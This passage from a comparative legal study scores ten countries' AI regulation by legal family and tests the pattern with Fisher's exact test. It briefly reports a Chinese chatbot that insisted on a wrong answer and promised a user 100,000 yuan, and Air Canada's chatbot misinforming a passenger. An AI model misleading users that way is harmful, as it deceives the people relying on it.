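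The Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms, is much less satisfied. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the 1987 statute on defective products "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The commission's proposals, published in October 2026 and summarised in its *Product liability*, would treat software and AI systems as products however the customer receives them, let courts presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, and compensate people for destroyed data. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law.

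The taskforce describes the law and the commission asks what it should be, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the proposals look a lot like the EU's new directive. Britain's strict liability for products also came from European legislation rather than from its own judges, since the 1987 statute implemented the old directive.

### Two weeks of permission in India

India tried the strictest form of control and dropped it almost immediately. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to seek the government's "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI (quoted in Nachiappan 2024, *India's Nimble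 AI Approach*).

Start-ups and investors protested, and within days a minister said the demand was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that didn't require permission. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that the ministry did so because of the industry's concerns.

Nachiappan regards the reversal as evidence of nimble policy. That's a generous reading, because the ministry had no clear power to enforce its demand. As IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out, such advisories are not binding under Indian law. The demand therefore scores 0 in law, though a company that feared the ministry might have treated it as a 4, much as OpenAI later treated a request from Washington. The episode still fits the hypothesis poorly, because a common-law government asked for control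 before release when a chatbot embarrassed it, and businesses, not judges, made it back down.

India now scores 1. Rules introduced in 2026 require online platforms to label AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that a platform that breaks the rules loses its legal protection from liability for what users post. Whether a chatbot company counts as such a platform depends on the service. The penalty is typical of common law because the state removes a legal protection and leaves much of the enforcement to people who sue. They can claim negligence, or go to a consumer commission under a 2019 statute on defective products, although it is unclear whether that statute covers software on its own.

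The score may rise. In October the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that the government had said only months earlier that it didn't need one. Ojha's Hindi article *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* (2026) says the law could include a risk framework for companies launching new AI services. Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper by early November. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that it still hadn't appeared on 6 December and that the ministry blamed the delay on new developments in advanced models.

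### Singapore, Australia and Canada

Singapore has no general AI statute and scores 0. It publishes voluntary guidance and offers companies free software for testing their systems. Someone harmed by an AI system has to rely mainly on contract or negligence, since Singapore has no general strict liability for products. Its judges have adapted old rules to software, as the taskforce expects English judges to do. In 2020 its highest court held that a currency exchange had broken its contract by cancelling trades. A fault had let two customers' accounts trade with another trader's program at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the program's owner had exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program.

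In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI and considered a new act to impose them. According to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, from the University of Zurich, the government instead chose a National AI Plan in December 2025, with voluntary standards and updates to existing laws. Enforceable online-safety codes do apply to some chatbots, so Australia scores 1. Its liability law is unusually generous to people injured by defective software. They have been able to sue the manufacturer without proving fault since 2011, because the Australian Consumer Law explicitly counts software as goods. The EU settled whether its own liability law covers software much later.

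In 2022 Canada's government proposed a law that would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and no replacement appears to have passed, so Canada scores 0. Negligence remains the main route to compensation, and it can be quick for small claims. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved relatives.

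Quebec has civil law while Canada's other provinces have common law, which allows a comparison within one country. Under Quebec's civil code, manufacturers are liable for dangerous defects without proof of fault. Its privacy law requires companies to assess in advance any new system that handles personal data, and to tell people when a computer alone has made a decision about them. Quebec therefore requires more before release than most of its common-law neighbours, as the first half of the hypothesis predicts, but it also makes money easier to recover afterwards. Quebec is only one province, and its privacy rules aren't specific to AI.

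### China's tests for chatbots

China has the strictest rules of the ten. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. An ordinary chatbot meets that description. The process works roughly like this:

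1. The provider tests its training data and its model against a set of technical requirements.
2. It sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province, which reviews them and tests the model itself.
3. The provincial office passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
4. If the regulator accepts the filing, the provider can open the service to the public.

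A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets the pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions. On a separate list of questions it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The 5 percent limit stops a developer from passing by making a chatbot that refuses everything.

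We score this a 4 because in practice companies wait for the result before opening a service to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, when the first group of services got through. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. On paper the requirement is less than a licence and might deserve a 3. An early draft required providers to apply for a security assessment *before* offering a service, but the final text dropped that word and mentions only assessment and filing. Using a 3 wouldn't change the count below.

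The Chinese government mostly checks for different things than the European one does. The first group of risks in the technical document concerns "core socialist values" and includes calls to overthrow the state, although another group covers discrimination. The hiring tool that rejected Ana probably wouldn't need a filing, because software that ranks applicants for an employer doesn't shape public opinion. The Chinese state licensed newspapers and broadcasters long before chatbots existed, so the filing requirement looks more like an extension of media control than a product of civil law.

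All this checking doesn't do much for Chinese victims. In a case reported in January 2026, a man sued after a chatbot gave him a wrong answer about a university, insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim. It held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, and that its answers were a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. The Air Canada passenger also had to show carelessness, but he could show that the airline had got its own prices wrong.

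### A Japanese law without penalties

Japan is a civil-law country, but its AI law is unlike the EU's. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government's policies, but the law doesn't penalize those that don't.

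Under Japan's AI law, the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give companies advice and guidance. In January 2026, officials asked X for better safeguards after its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of real people, but the law gave them little power to do more. Japan scores 0 rather than 1 because the law's duty to cooperate is unenforceable.

Ministers wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. They thought existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, could deal with most of the harm. This is close to the British position, although Japan's law is of German origin. Injured people can sue for negligence under the civil code. Japan's 1994 product liability statute removes the need to prove fault but covers only movable things, so it would help Marta in a claim over a lift but would not help the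 user of a chatbot.

### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A company must decide in advance whether its product is "high-impact", a category that includes software for hiring and loans, and it can ask the ministry if it isn't sure. If the product is high-impact, the company has to manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have additional safety duties. No outsider has to approve the product, so South Korea is a 3, but a weak one. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Like Japan's, Korean product liability law covers only movable things. But Korean courts can award punitive damages, usually thought of as a common-law remedy, of up to three times the loss if a manufacturer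 knew about a dangerous defect and did nothing, and someone was seriously hurt.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026, but products already in use have until at least March 2027 to comply. Providers sort their own systems into three levels of risk and must notify the science ministry before launching a system in the upper two. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment. The prime minister can list those that require an outside certificate, and providers may assess the others themselves. Vietnam therefore scores 3, with 4 for the listed systems. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everybody followed the rules, the company using it must compensate the victim.

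Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would require an impact assessment for high-risk systems and would probably earn Brazil a 3 once in force. According to the AI Policy Observatory, the lower house hadn't voted on it by the end of 2025, and it would take effect only a year after the president signed it. Even if it has passed since then, it can't be in force yet, so Brazil scores 0.

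Suing is easier in Brazil than in most of the ten countries. Under its 1990 consumer code, suppliers are liable for defective products and services without proof of fault, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. A judge can also make the company disprove the claim, and consumer associations and prosecutors can sue on behalf of groups. Brazil is nearly the opposite of what both halves of the hypothesis predict for a civil-law country.

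### Eight out of ten

We count a score of 3 or 4 as "strict", because at those levels somebody has to check the product before release. A common-law country fits the first half of the hypothesis if it scores 0 to 2, and a civil-law country fits if it scores 3 or 4.

| Country | Legal family | Score | Fits? | Can victims of standalone software sue without proving fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Common law | 0 | Yes | No |
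| India | Common law | 1 | Yes | Unclear |
| Singapore | Common law | 0 | Yes | No |
| Australia | Common law | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Common law | 0 | Yes | Generally not |
| Japan | Civil law | 0 | No | No |
| South Korea | Civil law | 3 | Yes | Probably not |
| China | Civil law (formerly coded socialist) | 4 | Yes | Probably not |
| Brazil | Civil law | 0 | No | Yes |
| Vietnam | Civil law (formerly coded socialist) | 3, or 4 for listed systems | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems |

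Eight of the ten countries fit the pattern, but a sample this small can produce a good fit by chance. Fisher's exact test measures how likely that is by keeping the totals fixed (five countries in each group, three strict countries overall) and calculating how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one.

If the label "strict" were assigned at random to three of the ten countries, all three would be civil-law countries in 10 of the 120 possible sets, a probability of about 0.08. We would have found it equally striking if all three were common-law countries. The usual version of the test counts those 10 sets too, which raises the probability to about 0.17. The hypothesis predicted the direction, so a supporter could fairly quote the lower figure, but neither is below 0.05, the customary threshold for statistical significance.

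Samples this small can hardly prove anything. Suppose four of the five civil-law countries had been strict and only one of the five common-law countries. Eight of the ten would also fit the pattern, but now five countries are strict, and there are 252 ways to choose them. The split is at least as uneven in 52 of those, so p is about 0.21.

The test also assumes that each country decided independently. It doesn't account for the choice of the ten countries or of where to draw the line, and both choices matter a lot.

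### How easily the count changes

| Change | Strict common-law countries | Strict civil-law countries | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 |
| Leave out China as a socialist legal system | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.17 |
| Leave out China and Vietnam | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.38 |
| Score China on hiring tools instead of chatbots | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.44 |
| Replace Vietnam with Taiwan | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.44 |
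| Count any score above 0 as strict | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Add the EU and the United States, one case each | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.06 |
| The same, with the United States as strict | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.24 |

Taiwan is as good a choice for the sample as Vietnam. Its commercial law is based on German law, and in December 2025 it passed an AI law that sets out principles, assigns tasks to ministries and contains no penalties, much like Japan's. With Taiwan included, three of the five civil-law countries have no enforceable AI requirements for ordinary software.

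South Korea's score is also debatable. Someone who gave more weight to its tiny fines and the year without enforcement might score it 2 instead of 3. If Taiwan also replaced Vietnam, China would be the only strict country left, and p would be 1.

The strongest result comes from adding the EU, which scores 3, and the United States, which scores 0 for federal law and 2 for California. That result depends on leaving out the federal government's actions in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models and OpenAI limit the release of another.

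Counting the EU's 27 members separately would make this uncertain result look overwhelming. If we group Ireland and Cyprus with the common-law countries and the other 25 members with the civil-law ones, and leave out the United States, 28 of 30 civil-law countries are strict, compared with 2 of 7 common-law countries, and p falls to about 0.0009. But the AI Act was one joint decision that binds every member, so it should count as one case. The American states are better candidates for separate cases because they pass different laws, as California and Arizona do, but nearly all of them have common law.

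### Sorting the countries another way

Legal family correctly sorts eight of the ten countries into strict and not strict. Sorting them by whether they are one-party states gets nine right (p = 0.07). China and Vietnam, the two one-party states, are both strict, and South Korea is the only strict country among the other eight. If Singapore, whose ruling party has never lost an election, is also counted as undemocratic, the number sorted correctly falls to eight.

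Governments that already control newspapers and websites have the officials and the motive to check chatbots, so this explanation is plausible for China. It is less convincing for Vietnam, whose law is mainly about risky products. We can't use these ten countries to test Amin and Ranjan's finding that legal family matters less where limits on government are weak, because both one-party states are civil-law countries. Among the other eight, one of the three civil-law countries is strict, and none of the five common-law countries is.

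Income predicts strictness less well. Two of the four poorest countries (India, Vietnam, Brazil and China) are strict, compared with one of the six richer ones, so income correctly sorts seven of the ten. The size of a country's AI industry is also a poor predictor. China and Britain had the most private AI investment of the ten in 2024, at $9.3 billion and $4.5 billion according to Stanford University's AI Index, but China has the strictest rules in the sample and Britain has none.

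Copying explains the *content* of the laws better than any of these. South Korea, Brazil and Canada all modelled AI bills on the EU's, and Vietnam's risk levels and conformity assessments also resemble the EU's. The AI Policy Observatory describes the Brazilian bill as heavily influenced by the EU. It also reports that Colombia's government submitted a similar bill in May 2025, which sorts systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and low-risk. China is an exception, because it wrote its rules for chatbots before the EU had finished its own.

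Countries that copied the European law also changed it. Brazil's senators added a rule on civil liability and individual rights, such as the right to contest a decision made by AI. One criticism of their bill is that Brazil lacks most of the laws on data and online platforms that the European law works alongside.

However, whether a country copied Europe's rules is a poor predictor of whether it is strict today. It correctly classifies seven of the ten countries, the same number as income. Two of the four countries that drafted European-style rules have them in force, but Canada's bill died and Brazil's isn't binding. Copying also doesn't closely follow legal families. Canada has mostly common law, and India may be the next to copy. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) urges India's government to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from Europe's mistakes and hold the state to the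 same standard as business.

If copying is common, it also weakens the statistics further. South Korea's and Vietnam's laws may be partial copies of the same law rather than independent decisions by two civil-law governments. This is a milder form of the EU problem, since a country can choose whether to copy and what to leave out.

### The second half of the hypothesis

The pattern does not extend to liability, shown in the last column of the first table. People harmed by standalone software can sue without proving fault in one common-law country, Australia, and in two civil-law countries, Brazil and Vietnam. If the hypothesis were right, more common-law than civil-law countries would allow this. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 1), but there is no sign that civil-law countries offset stricter requirements before release by making it harder to recover money afterwards.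 Vietnam, for example, is comparatively strict at both stages, while Singapore demands little at either.

Legal family is a better predictor of how claimants get evidence. All five common-law countries have some form of discovery, while the civil-law ones generally rely on narrower orders from the judge. A claimant in Toronto may have to prove that the developer was careless but be able to read its emails, whereas one in São Paulo may never see the emails but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

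### No published test

No published study appears to have tested whether legal origin predicts countries' AI rules. The existing comparisons have other aims and cover few places. Nizza compared the EU with the United States. *The role of statutory law in regulating artificial intelligence* examines legislation and cases in the EU, the United States, China, Brazil and Britain, using legal analysis rather than statistics.

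*Comparing Apples to Oranges* finds that China and the United States mostly regulate particular technologies, such as generative AI, while the EU, Canada and Brazil regulate both technologies and uses, such as health care. Each group includes both common-law and civil-law systems, but five cases are too few to rule out a link between legal tradition and what a jurisdiction regulates.

Twenty countries could be enough for a proper test. If none of ten common-law countries and six of ten civil-law countries were strict, the same proportions as here, p would be about 0.01. The difficulty would be finding twenty governments that had decided independently. Researchers would also need to score each law without knowing its country, to avoid the kind of coding errors that Spamann found in the work on investor protection. The AI Policy Observatory's summaries, which describe every country under the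 same headings, would be a reasonable place to start, but their dates vary. In March 2026 the entry for Australia was new, while those for Brazil and Colombia were nine months old, and several countries' scores could change within a year.
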